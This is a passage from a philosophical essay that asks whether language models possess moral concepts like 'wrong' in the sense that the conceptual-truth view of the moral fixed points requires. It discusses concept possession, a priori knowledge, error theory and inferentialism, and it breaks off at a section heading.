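# Do language models possess moral concepts in the sense that conceptual truths require?

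## Why does it matter whether a model has the concept "wrong"?

Suppose someone asks a language model whether it is wrong to humiliate another person simply for pleasure, and the model answers yes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and current models answer questions like this fluently. Does the answer show that the model understands wrongness? That depends partly on facts about the model and partly on the philosophical question of what it takes to have a moral concept.

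The example comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argued that certain basic moral claims, including the one about humiliation, are true in virtue of the concepts they contain. If they are right, a person who properly understands "wrong" needs no further evidence to see that humiliating people for fun is wrong, much as a person who understands "set" and "member" needs no further evidence that sets with the same members are identical. A model would then be in a position to make a few correct moral judgments just by having the concept. Without it, the model could still output "yes", but that output would not be a judgment about wrongness.

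Most tests of models do not distinguish between these two possibilities. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize existing evaluations for looking mainly at whether models match human judgments, which may not be enough evidence when people use models as moral advisers or leave ethical decisions to them. A model can come to match human judgments in several ways, so it helps to know how it learns to answer.

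### How a model learns to answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first stage of learning, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token that might come next, given all the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the model should assign most of the probability to "be". A loss function measures how far off the prediction was, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly to reduce the loss. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) says this process is repeated on text that often runs to trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

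Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples of prompts and good responses. They then adjust it to favour the kinds of responses that human raters ranked highest, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

Each stage of training could explain the "yes" without assuming that the model grasps wrongness. People who write about humiliating others for fun mostly condemn it, so a base model is likely to predict condemnation. Raters who prefer harmless responses are then unlikely to favour a "no".

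The fact that a language model predicts tokens doesn't show that it has no grasp of the concept "wrong". Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. People who make it overlook post-training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Grammar is a good counterexample. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose between "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is", but modern models' predictions are sensitive to which noun is the subject. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activations, its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information. Nobody programmed the rule into the model, which learned it because it helps with prediction.

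The grammar example shows that being trained to predict text doesn't imply that a model understands nothing. But something similar may not happen with "wrong", because grammatical agreement, unlike wrongness, is a feature of text.

It also shows why a single answer is weak evidence. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the capacity the task is meant to reveal. A model may perform well because the test items, or very similar ones, appeared in its training text, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers. It may also perform badly for reasons unrelated to the capacity in question. The question about humiliation is a poor test of competence because nearly every way of reaching an answer, thoughtful or not, leads to "yes".

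### Words and concepts

The English word "wrong" doesn't always express a moral concept, as in "the wrong train" or "the wrong answer", and a person who speaks no English can think that humiliating people is wrong without knowing the word. According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, the word "wrong" could have meant something else and still been the same word, but the concept must be about wrongness to be the concept it is. They apply this distinction to a person who sincerely calls recreational slaughter good. He may use "good" to mean whatever serves his own ends, in which case he shares the word with other people but not the concept, and they are not having a moral disagreement.

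Philosophers and psychologists use "concept" in somewhat different ways. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau follow a tradition that they trace from Aristotle to Frege, in which concepts are abstract, sharable ways of thinking about objects and properties. These concepts make up propositions and exist whether or not anyone uses them. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) follows cognitive science in treating a concept as a mental representation, a physical item in the thinker that refers to something in the world and recurs in different thoughts. The two usages are compatible when the question is about models. We can ask whether a model grasps the abstract concept "wrong", or whether it contains a representation that plays that concept's role. Both questions are about concept possession, the ability to think thoughts that contain the concept. Theories differ over what this ability requires.

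Having a concept is also different from having a lot of information. Shea uses the term "conceptions" for the beliefs, examples and associations that a thinker stores about a thing and draws on to classify it. Two people can share the concept of a bird but have rather different conceptions of birds. The distinction matters for models because pretraining text contains a vast amount of information about what people have called wrong. A reference library contains this information too, and nobody thinks that the library has the concept.

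The library plausibly lacks the ability to use the concept "wrong" in a new thought. Many theorists hold that concepts must recombine freely, a requirement that the philosopher Gareth Evans introduced in 1982 as the generality constraint. In Shea's example, a thinker who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think that Anji loves Bryce and also that Bryce loves Anji. More generally, she can think that *a* loves *b* for any individuals *a* and *b* of whom she has concepts. A child who has learned "lying is wrong" as a set phrase, but cannot even wonder whether hiding a toy is wrong or whether something her brother did was wrong, does not yet have the concept.

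Researchers test whether models can recombine what they have learned by restricting the training data and then testing the models on new combinations. For example, a certain word might occur in the training data only as the subject of a sentence. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers (the type of network behind most language models) are almost perfect at placing known words in familiar grammatical structures. On early tests, they failed almost completely when the structure was new, such as a deeper nesting of phrases than any in the training data. Researchers later traced part of that failure to quirks of the tests, and performance improved considerably once those quirks were removed. They still dispute how systematic the underlying ability is.

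These results give some support to the view that models have concepts, but they do little to show that models have the concept "wrong". The generality constraint is about recombining thoughts, while the tests only cover recombining words. Free recombination is also at best necessary for having a concept, not sufficient, since a model could use "wrong" in any number of new, grammatical sentences and still mean nothing moral by it.

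### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are moral nonnaturalists: they hold that there are moral truths which natural facts alone do not make true. Critics have long asked how anyone could know such truths, given how much people disagree about morality and how much evolution may have shaped their moral beliefs. The reply in *The moral fixed points* is that some moral truths are conceptual truths, and that one can know a conceptual truth by understanding it. There are ten examples on the list, which the two philosophers regard as incomplete and open to correction. Four of them, slightly reworded, are these:

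- Humiliating others simply for pleasure is pro tanto wrong.
- Torturing people merely because they have caused you some inconvenience is pro tanto wrong.
- It is pro tanto wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on merely for the sake of convenience.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.

An act is pro tanto wrong if there is a moral consideration against it, which other considerations may outweigh. The qualifier makes the claims much more modest than saying that the concept "wrong" settles what anyone should do all things considered.

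Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call these propositions fixed points because they mark the boundaries of morality as a subject. A body of norms that left out enough of them would be some other kind of normative system. A person who rejected many of them would not really be thinking about morality, and one who rejected a few would be, to that extent, an incompetent moral thinker. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call this failing conceptual deficiency, which covers lacking a concept, grasping it badly and failing to acknowledge what it plainly implies.

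Strictly, each fixed point also begins with the qualification "for beings like us, in worlds like ours". Beings like us are mortal and embodied, feel pleasure and pain, and are capable of friendship and self-esteem, among other things. Worlds like ours have roughly our laws of nature, and people in them do not pop in and out of existence. The qualification excludes bizarre cases. If people spontaneously regenerated shortly after being killed, perhaps killing them would not be even pro tanto wrong.

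The qualification does not exclude language models, even though they are not mortal or embodied in the relevant way. It concerns the beings whom the norms govern, here the people who humiliate others and the people who are humiliated, and places no condition on who may think about them. As far as this qualification goes, a bodiless intelligence that had never felt shame could judge that one human being had wronged another. Perhaps such an intelligence could not acquire the concept "wrong" without a body or feelings. That would be a serious obstacle, but it would come from a theory of concept possession, not from the qualification.

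### What makes a truth conceptual

The definition at the centre of the view is short. A proposition of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth if it belongs to the essence of the concept F that, necessarily, whatever satisfies x also satisfies F. The essence of a thing is what it is to be that thing, and something satisfies a concept when it falls under it. (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau present this as a sufficient condition and leave open whether it is also necessary.)

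In the claim about humiliation, x is "humiliating others simply for pleasure" and F is "being wrong". The claim is a conceptual truth if "being wrong" is the concept it is partly because, for beings like us in worlds like ours, any act of humiliating others simply for pleasure is necessarily wrong. The two concepts are still different, since many wrong acts humiliate nobody.

Conceptual truths in this sense are propositions, whereas analytic truths, on one familiar understanding, are sentences that are true because of what their words mean. Conceptual truths need not be trivial or obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that it is a conceptual truth that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, which was far from evident before 1963. They look instead for four signs: a conceptual truth is necessary if true at all; it helps fix what counts as the subject matter; its denial tends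 to bewilder people who are competent with the concepts; and one can know it a priori, just by adequately understanding the concepts and how they are related. They treat these signs as evidence and do not claim that together they prove a proposition is a conceptual truth.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau connect the bare concept "wrong" to creatures who can suffer humiliation through a chain of claims, adapting an idea of the philosopher Kit Fine. "Wrong" applies only to the behaviour of rational agents, that is, beings who can form intentions and carry them out. Ordinary human beings are necessarily such agents, and they are mortal, embodied and open to pain. But this chain leads from "wrong" to human beings, and a fixed point has to lead from humiliation to wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau concede that the chain does not by itself establish any fixed point, so their case depends mostly on the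 four signs and on how well the view answers its critics.

### The argument about models

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau were writing about human thinkers. It is easy enough, though, to extend their view to models:

1. The moral fixed points are conceptual truths.
2. Whoever adequately grasps the concepts in a conceptual truth can see that it is true.
3. Models use words such as "wrong" and "cruel" competently.
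4. So models grasp the concepts that these words express.
5. So fixed-point judgments come automatically to models.

Philosophers dispute step 1. In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) compare the fixed points with the claim that God rewards benevolence. That claim could not be a conceptual truth, even if someone regards it as essential to Christianity, because it requires God to exist, and no concept guarantees that. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Likewise, they argue, no concept guarantees that anything is wrong, so at most it is a conceptual truth that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong.

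A defender might reply that wrongness, unlike God, requires nothing more of the world once the slaughter has taken place. Evers and Streumer answer that a rival concept could be defended in the same way. Some people might have a concept, "wrong-anti", that guides their conduct as "wrong" guides other people's, but applies to *stopping* recreational slaughter. If "wrong" requires nothing more of the world, neither does "wrong-anti", and these people have conceptual truths of their own. This objection is hard for a moral realist to answer. If it succeeds and only the conditional is a conceptual truth, a model's unqualified "yes" to the question about humiliation goes beyond what its grasp of "wrong" could guarantee.

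Ingram's *The Moral Fixed Points* (2015) raises the case of error theorists, who think that moral talk purports to describe moral facts but that there are none. They agree with nonnaturalists about what moral concepts are like and disagree about what exists, so it is hard to say what their conceptual failing is supposed to be. The view that some moral truths are conceptual still has defenders. *The Moral Universe*, by Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, devotes a chapter to such truths, and Swinburne's *How to Define 'Moral Realism'* (2024) builds fixed points into its definition of a morally good action.

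The thesis that the fixed points are conceptual truths is disputed, but it can still serve as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, much more is needed to show that a model's words express judgments.

The plausibility of step 2 depends on what "adequately" requires. If grasping a concept adequately includes being ready to affirm the fixed points, step 2 holds, but it is harder to show that a model has such a grasp. If it requires less, a thinker might grasp the concept adequately and still not affirm the fixed points.

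Step 3 is an empirical claim about competence. Its truth depends on whether models apply moral terms consistently, for instance when someone rewords a case without changing anything morally relevant.

Step 4 moves from competent use of a word to a grasp of the concept, and whether that move works depends on what fixes a concept. Perhaps a concept is fixed by its role in reasoning, in which case the question is whether a model can learn from patterns of words what follows from calling an act wrong. That role may also have to include guiding choice. Or perhaps a model's word "wrong" is about wrongness because the people whose text it learned from used the word that way. The answer may also vary from term to term, since "cruel" both describes and condemns an act, while "wrong" does little describing.

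Step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps. Someone who *can* see that a claim is true may not accept it automatically, and a model that has the concept "wrong" may still answer the question about humiliation from a stock of learned answers. So showing that a model has the concept would not settle where its "yes" came from.

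## What grasp do conceptual truths require, and would it make assent automatic?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that anyone who adequately understands "wrong" can know the moral fixed points, but they give no separate theory of adequate understanding. A reader has to infer what they require from the marks by which they recognise a conceptual truth and from their account of what has gone wrong when someone rejects one.

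### The four marks

Necessity and framework status, two marks of a conceptual truth, are properties of the proposition itself. A proposition has framework status when it helps fix what counts as the subject matter. In Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's example from theology, someone who rejects "God is a perfect being" but keeps talking about God is probably not using the theist's concept of God.

Whether a denial is bewildering depends partly on the thinker. Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects moral realism, writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of her captive mother is wrong, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau take this as the kind of evidence one should expect for a conceptual truth. But framework status does not guarantee bewilderment. An error theorist could agree that nothing would count as morality without the fixed points and still think it sane to reject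 them. On the error theorist's view, the fixed points could be true only if people had reasons to act regardless of what they wanted, and nobody has such reasons.

Using bewilderment to test whether a model is a competent thinker is circular, because only the bewilderment of competent thinkers counts. Evers and Streumer also point out that error theorists can explain why people recoil from denials of the fixed points by saying that error theory is emotionally hard to accept. On either explanation, we should expect people to write a lot of shocked text about those who deny the fixed points, and a model that learned from this text could produce shocked replies too.

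The mark that matters most for models is a priori knowability, or knowability through understanding alone. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau allow that a thinker may need experience to acquire a concept and still know a priori what follows from it, so learning everything about "wrong" from text doesn't by itself rule out such knowledge for a model. A child learns "wrong" from adults who tell her, among other things, that hitting is wrong. The question for both the child and the model is whether they can later see the truth of such claims by understanding them or are only remembering what they were told.

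The fixed points also require more understanding than "murder is wrong" does. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then replacing it with that synonym gives "wrongful killing is wrong", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* uses to illustrate analytic truth. The new sentence is true by its logical form, so a model could get it right without any idea of which killings are wrong. No such replacement turns the claim about humiliation into a truth of logic, so anyone who sees that it is true just by understanding it must understand something about which acts are wrong.

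### Four ways to fall short

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine a nihilist who sincerely denies every moral fixed point. He has no odd factual beliefs, such as that people enjoy pain. He may hate cruelty, and he may admit that killing a child in front of its mother seems wrong to him, but he denies that it would be immoral. They conclude that he has a conceptual deficiency, which can take four forms. Each form has a counterpart in language models, and whether models possess moral concepts would depend on which counterpart we consider.

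A model might lack the concept "wrong" altogether and use the word only for what people tend to condemn. It would still answer that humiliating others for pleasure is wrong, and it would give the expected answer to most other moral questions. It would answer incorrectly when what people condemn differs from what is wrong, for example by saying that humiliating a prisoner stops being wrong once the whole town approves.

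A thinker with an inadequate grasp has the concept but fails to see that it applies to some paradigm cases. A model with this problem would condemn theft and assault but find nothing wrong with making a new colleague cry at a party to amuse everyone else. Telling it more about the party would not help, since it already has the facts right.

Someone with a confused grasp of "wrong" might think it does not apply to acts against an out-group, such as people conquered in battle. A model with the same confusion would condemn humiliating a neighbour but approve of humiliating a captured enemy. A model could plausibly end up like this, because people have written plenty of text that makes the exception.

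Finally, a thinker may fail to appreciate or acknowledge what the concept plainly implies. The nihilist may have read the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be too strange to exist. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also give the example of Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by his love of his people. A model that resisted as Mackie did might answer that humiliating people for fun certainly seems wrong, but strictly speaking nothing is wrong, because there are no moral facts.

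A model that replies that it does not take sides on moral questions hasn't denied that an act is wrong, even if developers instilled the habit in post-training. Such a habit might seem to fit the definition, which covers anything in a person's psychology or situation that inhibits him from acknowledging that an act is wrong. But a refusal to answer is compatible with understanding the question, just as a judge who refuses to comment on a pending case may understand the law perfectly well. A test that scored such refusals as moral errors would be measuring the wrong thing.

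Cuneo and Shafer-Landau stress that a conceptual deficiency need not be a confusion, and need not be the only or the deepest thing wrong with the person who has it. This breadth matters for the argument about models, because someone who fails to acknowledge an implication may have the concept and understand it quite well by ordinary standards. If an "adequate" grasp only rules out lacking the concept, missing paradigm cases and being confused, a thinker can have an adequate grasp and still reject a fixed point. If it also rules out failures of acknowledgement, nobody with an adequate grasp rejects a fixed point, but only because we count accepting it as part of an adequate grasp.

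They do say that *fully* competent thinkers cannot disagree about the fixed points. But they define deficiency so broadly that this is close to true by stipulation, and it doesn't help us predict what a model that has the concept "wrong" will answer.

Competence also comes in degrees, since someone who rejects only a few fixed points is still a partly competent moral thinker. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau don't say how many a person can reject before they are no longer thinking about morality at all, and they compare the problem to drawing boundaries in other areas. So one bad answer from a model would not show that it lacks the concept. Bad answers about most of the fixed points would be much stronger evidence, provided the model understood the questions and was not playing a role.

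### Three senses of "automatic"

The claim that fixed-point judgments come automatically to anyone who has the concept could mean at least three things:

- **Guarantee:** whoever has the concept accepts the fixed points.
- **Disposition:** whoever has the concept tends to accept the fixed points on considering them, though something may get in the way.
- **Justification:** whoever understands the concept adequately has all that is needed to know the fixed points, and may or may not go on to accept them.

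Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that grasping a conceptual truth guarantees assent to it. They think the fixed points are very evident, but not evident to the highest degree. While we attend carefully to the claim that torturing others just for fun is wrong, it is very hard to conceive of a case in which there is nothing wrong with it. When our attention moves elsewhere, we can wonder whether we have underrated Mackie. Similarly, it is hard to see how there could be no numbers while thinking about 2 + 3 = 5, but afterward one can wonder whether the philosopher Hartry Field was right to argue that there are none. They write that "our position does not imply that it is incoherent to deny a conceptual truth". They need this concession because the philosopher David Copp had argued that the fixed points are not conceptual truths, on the ground that one can deny them without incoherence.

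Critics of moral realism argue that people disagree too much about morality for anyone to have moral knowledge. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that only disagreement among competent people counts, and that competence brings a disposition to sincerely affirm the fixed points when contemplating them. If someone refuses to affirm one, we should look for what is interfering, such as prejudice, ignorance of the facts, limited imagination or a bad philosophical argument.

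Post-training could mask a model's disposition to affirm the fixed points, just as thick padding can keep a fragile glass from ever breaking. It is harder to say what *sincere* affirmation would be for a model. If a user asks for a monologue by a sadistic tyrant and the model writes that humiliating the weak is a noble pastime, the model hasn't denied a fixed point, any more than a novelist would have. But a "yes" in its usual role of helpful assistant is not obviously a sincere affirmation either. To decide whether a model has the disposition, we need a way to tell which outputs express what the model itself accepts, if it accepts anything.

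Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use justification to answer a different critic, who says that moral facts don't cause anything and so can't explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable. Their example is the fact that whatever is actual is possible. This fact doesn't cause anything either, but we know it because we grasp the concepts "actual" and "possible" and base our belief on that grasp. They say we know the moral fixed points in the same way.

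Grasping a concept is therefore not enough for knowledge of this kind, since the belief has to rest on that grasp. A woman might understand "wrong" well enough to know that humiliating people is wrong, yet believe it only because her mother told her so. A model could easily be in the same situation. Even if it grasped "wrong", its "yes" might come entirely from remembered text, and then its grasp would not justify the answer.

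### People who understand and still say no

Error theorists are the hardest case for the view that understanding produces assent, because many of them are experts on moral concepts. They agree with nonnaturalists about what "wrong" means, so Ingram argues that defenders of the view can only accuse them of failing to appreciate what their concepts imply. Without independent support, that accusation is merely a way of protecting the view. The support offered is that error theorists use a suspect method, because they give up highly evident moral claims on the basis of controversial metaphysical ones.

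Ingram replies that philosophers often reject claims that seem evident, such as that time is real or that people have free will, on the strength of controversial arguments. One respectable way to do this is to start with one's intuitions, make them consistent, look for a theory that vindicates them, revise the theory when it runs into trouble, and conclude that the intuitions were mistaken only when the revisions fail. An error theorist could have followed every step. He may have made a mistake along the way, but a mistake about whether nonnatural facts are too mysterious to exist does not look like a failure to understand "wrong".

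Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, answers Ingram by separating intuitive grasp from theoretical acknowledgement. When error theorists consider torturing children for fun, they have the same "almost automatic" reaction as everyone else. They then resist it on reflection because a theory has convinced them. According to Kyriacou, the intuition is reliable in this case and reflection misleads them, although reflection often corrects hasty intuitions. He suggests that error theorists are only "meta-conceptually" deficient, meaning that they apply moral concepts reliably but fail to recognise the status of the truths they grasp.

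Other people may be deficient in ordinary moral judgment, which Kyriacou attributes to vices such as callousness and sadism. He cites some psychologists and philosophers who think psychopaths may process a word like "rape" much as they process "table". It isn't clear what would count as a vice in a language model, but he allows that his reply would work without the appeal to character.

The reply concedes much to Ingram. If error theorists' grasp of "wrong" is not deficient, then rejecting a fixed point is not by itself a sign of poor grasp, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's charge holds only because they use "deficiency" so broadly. But Kyriacou's account fits the disposition well. As Kyriacou notes, the error theorist Jonas Olson accepts that someone can believe a moral claim in the moment while being disposed to deny it in detached reflection. Streumer has defended an error theory about all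 normative judgments but does not believe it, because he thinks nobody can.

Suppose a model condemns humiliation when asked about a particular case, but denies that anything is morally wrong after working through a long argument in metaethics. This inconsistency would not show that it lacks the concept, since thoughtful people show the same inconsistency.

Evers and Streumer argue that rejecting a fixed point doesn't show that someone is incompetent. Error theorists can accept Evers and Streumer's conditional, that if anything is wrong, humiliating people for pleasure is wrong, and still deny that anything is wrong. One might reply that, by the same reasoning, "unmarried men are bachelors" could be a conceptual truth only if we added "if anything is a bachelor". Evers and Streumer answer that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are the same concept, so a man only has to be unmarried to be a bachelor.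 But "wrong" is a different concept from "humiliating others for pleasure", and it applies only if something is actually wrong.

Their objection suggests that it would be better to ask models about the conditional. Nonnaturalists and error theorists can both accept it, so rejecting it would be stronger evidence that a model has a poor grasp of "wrong" than rejecting the unqualified claim. Most tests ask only about the unqualified claim, so they don't separate a model's grasp of "wrong" from any position it takes on whether anything is wrong.

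The philosopher Preston Werner objects to the inference in the other direction, from competence to truth. He argues that if competence with moral terms guarantees that some of our moral beliefs are true, nonnaturalists can no longer account for the robustly normative content they take those beliefs to have. The people with the concept "wrong-anti", who condemn *stopping* recreational slaughter, help show why this is a worry. They are perfectly competent with their own concept, so if competence guaranteed some true beliefs for us, it would do the same for them.

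Timothy Williamson goes further and denies that understanding a truth ever requires assenting to it. An expert with unorthodox views in logic might reject even "every vixen is a female fox" and still understand the sentence by all ordinary standards.

### A stronger kind of possession

Perhaps these cases only show that *ordinary* possession of a concept is too weak to guarantee assent. In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) proposed a stronger notion, determinate possession, which he equated with understanding the concept. Someone can possess a concept in a weaker, nominal sense just by having beliefs or other attitudes whose content includes it, even if she partly misunderstands it. To possess it determinately, she must have intuitions about it that follow a certain kind of reliable pattern. Bealer (1996) also included a capacity for intuitions about how the concept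 behaves in his account of determinate possession.

*A Theory of the A Priori* (Bealer 1999) uses "intuition" to mean a conscious episode in which something *seems* true. One of De Morgan's laws may seem neither true nor false when a student first meets it, then suddenly seem true after a moment's thought. In the relevant intuitions, the content also seems necessary. For example, it seems that if P is true, then "not P" has to be false. A hunch that an undermined house will fall is different, because we can imagine the house staying up.

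Intuition is different from belief. Bealer still has the intuition that every sentence is true just when things are as it says they are, but he doesn't believe this, because of the liar paradox (the contradiction that arises from "this sentence is false"). Likewise, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

So even determinate possession does not guarantee assent. An error theorist could have all the right intuitions about "wrong" and believe none of them. Determinate possession also does not guarantee that every intuition is correct. Bealer thinks only that, necessarily, if someone in good enough cognitive conditions built a theory from her intuitions, the theory would correctly sort *most* of them into true and false. This follows from what it is to understand the concepts involved. A thinker who determinately possessed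 "wrong" could still be mistaken about one of the fixed points, as long as such a theory would sort most of her intuitions correctly.

For models, this makes a single "yes" matter less than the pattern of answers over many cases, including cases that nobody has written about. A model might well do better across such cases than many people. Bealer's theory would still deny that the model determinately possesses the concept if nothing consciously seems true to it, because the theory requires a reliable pattern in what seems true to the model, not just in its answers.

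One of Bealer's thought experiments gives some reason to take this seriously. He imagines a creature that makes reliable guesses about very difficult necessary truths because beings on a distant planet, who have worked these truths out by reasoning, plant the guesses in its mind by telepathy. The creature could never have established the truths itself and has no idea that the beings exist. Bealer thinks that if it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the guess plainly gives it no evidence for the theorem, however reliable its guesses are.

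A language model is in a somewhat similar position. Other beings thought about cruelty and humiliation, their conclusions went into the training text, and now the model reliably outputs some of those conclusions. But the creature can do nothing with its guesses, while a model may be able to apply what it has learned to a new case, or work out which change to the case would alter the verdict. The more it can do this, the less it resembles the creature. The thought experiment shows that reliable output isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that what's missing is consciousness, because the creature also can't reason about the truths it guesses.

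### Does the truth have to feel obvious?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also appeal to experience, but only in a footnote they describe as speculative. They admit that they have no worked-out view of what makes a proposition evident, but they suggest comparing what it is like to consider "no dogs are bathtubs" with what it is like to consider "all dogs are bathtubs". The first seems true, indeed necessarily true, and accepting it feels natural and correct, while the second brings no such experience. Following the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, they call the experience of considering the first impulsional evidence. When a proposition would be necessary if true, and is so evident in this way that rejecting it would baffle competent people, they count that as evidence that it is a conceptual truth.

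On this proposal, the experience is evidence about the proposition, and the footnote doesn't make it a condition for grasping the concepts. Humans could therefore supply the evidence that the claim about humiliation is a conceptual truth, and a model that felt nothing could still grasp that truth. Ruling this out would require adding a theory like Bealer's, on which understanding itself involves conscious seemings.

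To know the fixed points by understanding them, and not from human testimony, a model would still need something that plays the role the feeling plays in people. It could be a state that leads the model to accept a proposition without inferring it from anything else, and that persists when someone argues for the opposite, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. This description doesn't mention experience, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's account seems to leave room for such a functional counterpart.

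A high probability for the word "yes" would not be enough, because the functional counterpart would have to distinguish what is evident from what is merely familiar. A model also gives a high probability to "Paris" as the capital of France, which is neither necessary nor knowable just by understanding "capital". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also suggest that "no promise is a quark" and "values are not sandwiches" are conceptual truths, and hardly anyone has written these sentences down. If a model treated them as necessary, but treated the location of the French capital as something that could have been different, familiarity would be a poor explanation. The fixed points are much harder to test in this way because they are both evident and familiar.

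### Assent does not prove grasp

Even if everyone who fully grasps "wrong" affirms the fixed points, someone could affirm them without that grasp. A soldier might use "wrong" to mean "against my commander's orders". If the commander happens to forbid humiliation, torture and the breaking of promises, the soldier will affirm the corresponding fixed points in the same words as others do. The difference in meaning will show only when the orders change, or when someone asks him whether the orders themselves could be wrong.

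A model's word "wrong" could similarly stand for what most people condemn, or for what human raters prefer a model to condemn. The fixed points are particularly poor tests for such substitutes. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau note that the fixed points have been endorsed almost universally across times and cultures, which is part of what makes them plausible as conceptual truths. A model that used "wrong" for what most people condemn would therefore give the same verdict on nearly every item on the list as a model that had the moral concept. Telling the two apart requires looking at how else a model uses the word, such as what it infers from calling an act wrong and whether it still calls the act wrong in a story where most people approve of it.

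## Can the patterns of moral words in text teach a model what follows from what?

The soldier who uses "wrong" for whatever his commander forbids affirms the same fixed points as other people, but he draws different conclusions from them. He thinks that humiliating a prisoner would stop being wrong if the orders changed. According to conceptual-role theory, this difference is enough to give him a different concept, because a concept's role in thought determines which concept it is. That role includes what leads a thinker to apply the concept, what she concludes from applying it, and what she takes it to rule out. On this view, a model would have the concept "wrong" if its internal states played the right role, and it might have learned that role from text.

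Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate the theory with the equation f = m · a, which they take from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining them. Most people who use it have little idea what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about mass are not empty. Everyday concepts may work similarly. Even a piece of clear glass or a bare barcode would be a postage stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

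### What a speaker has to know about "cruel"

Robert Brandom has developed a detailed version of the theory that concentrates on inference. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) distinguishes three ways in which one claim can bear on another. A claim *commits* a speaker to other claims, whether or not she realises it. It *entitles* her to a further claim when it gives her a reason that other facts could still defeat. For example, a red sky at night is a reason to expect fine weather unless the barometer is falling. Two claims are *incompatible* when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Someone can say both that she will work in her office all day tomorrow and that she will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, but she is then entitled to neither claim.

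Brandom's distinctions help to show what a competent speaker has to know about "cruel", although he does not explain when the word applies. Suppose that Dana reads her brother's diary aloud to his friends, and someone calls this cruel. The remark is justified if the reading hurt him, Dana knew that it would, and she either enjoyed his distress or did not care about it. Her laughing while he cried is evidence that entitles an onlooker to call her cruel, but she may have been laughing from nerves.

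Anyone who calls the act cruel is committed to saying that Dana had a reason not to do it, and to criticizing her for it. Calling the act harmful would not commit him to the criticism, since people can do harm by accident. He has to take the remark back if it turns out that Dana thought the notebook contained a story her brother wanted her to perform. Causing pain knowingly is not enough for cruelty either. A dentist knows that the injection will hurt, but she isn't cruel if she minds the pain and causes no more of it than she has to.

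Whether a thinker must also be *moved* by thoughts about cruelty is a further question. The inferences alone are a lot to learn.

### What text can carry

Linguists in the 1950s proposed that the contexts in which a word occurs determine its meaning. But a learner can know which contexts a word occurs in, which is called distributional competence, without yet knowing what follows from sentences that use it. "Cruel" and "kind" both fit the gap in "He was ___ to his sister" and in a great many other sentences. A learner that kept track only of neighbouring words would find the two very similar, even though they support opposite conclusions.

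Training a language model to predict longer stretches of text rewards it for keeping track of some of what follows from "cruel". After "He was cruel to his sister", the sentence "She ran upstairs in tears" is more likely than "She thanked him", and after "He was kind to his sister" the reverse is true. Training also rewards the model for tracking what supports the word and what excludes it, because people write down their accusations and excuses. For example, they write that something was cruel because she knew it would hurt him, or that it wasn't cruel because she had no idea.

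Text is a worse guide to which inferences are *good*. People have also written that a punishment wasn't cruel because the victims were slaves, or that a prank wasn't cruel because everybody laughed. These excuses have the same form as the excuse that Dana had no idea. Text also contains objections to them, but training on next-token prediction rewards the better argument only when it is also the more likely continuation. A model that learned inferences in proportion to their frequency would learn a mixture of good and bad ones, and it would need to use some of them to correct others, as people do.

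A model that outputs a good inference may only be reproducing a familiar sequence of words. "You should apologise" often follows "That was cruel", and a model could produce one after the other the way people say "Bless you" after a sneeze. To draw the inference, it would have to reach the conclusion because of what the premise means. We can test for this by changing the details of Dana's case. If her brother had begged her to read the diary out, the charge of cruelty and the demand for an apology should both go. If she had played a private voice message instead, both should stay. If he was abroad and never found out, a competent speaker would have to think about whether they still apply.

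Requiring the model to contain and consult a rule about cruelty and apologies would be asking too much, though. People go straight from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", without the premise that all apples are fruit. Philosophers call such inferences material, because they depend on what the words mean and not on logical form. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that models' inferences are material too. A model's weights come to reflect the inferences that people make in the training text, without developers programming in rules of logic. This answers the objection that models cannot infer anything because they have no rules. But saying "Bless you" after a sneeze doesn't require a rule either, so it remains open whether a given pattern in a model is an inference or only a habit.

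### The octopus and the moon

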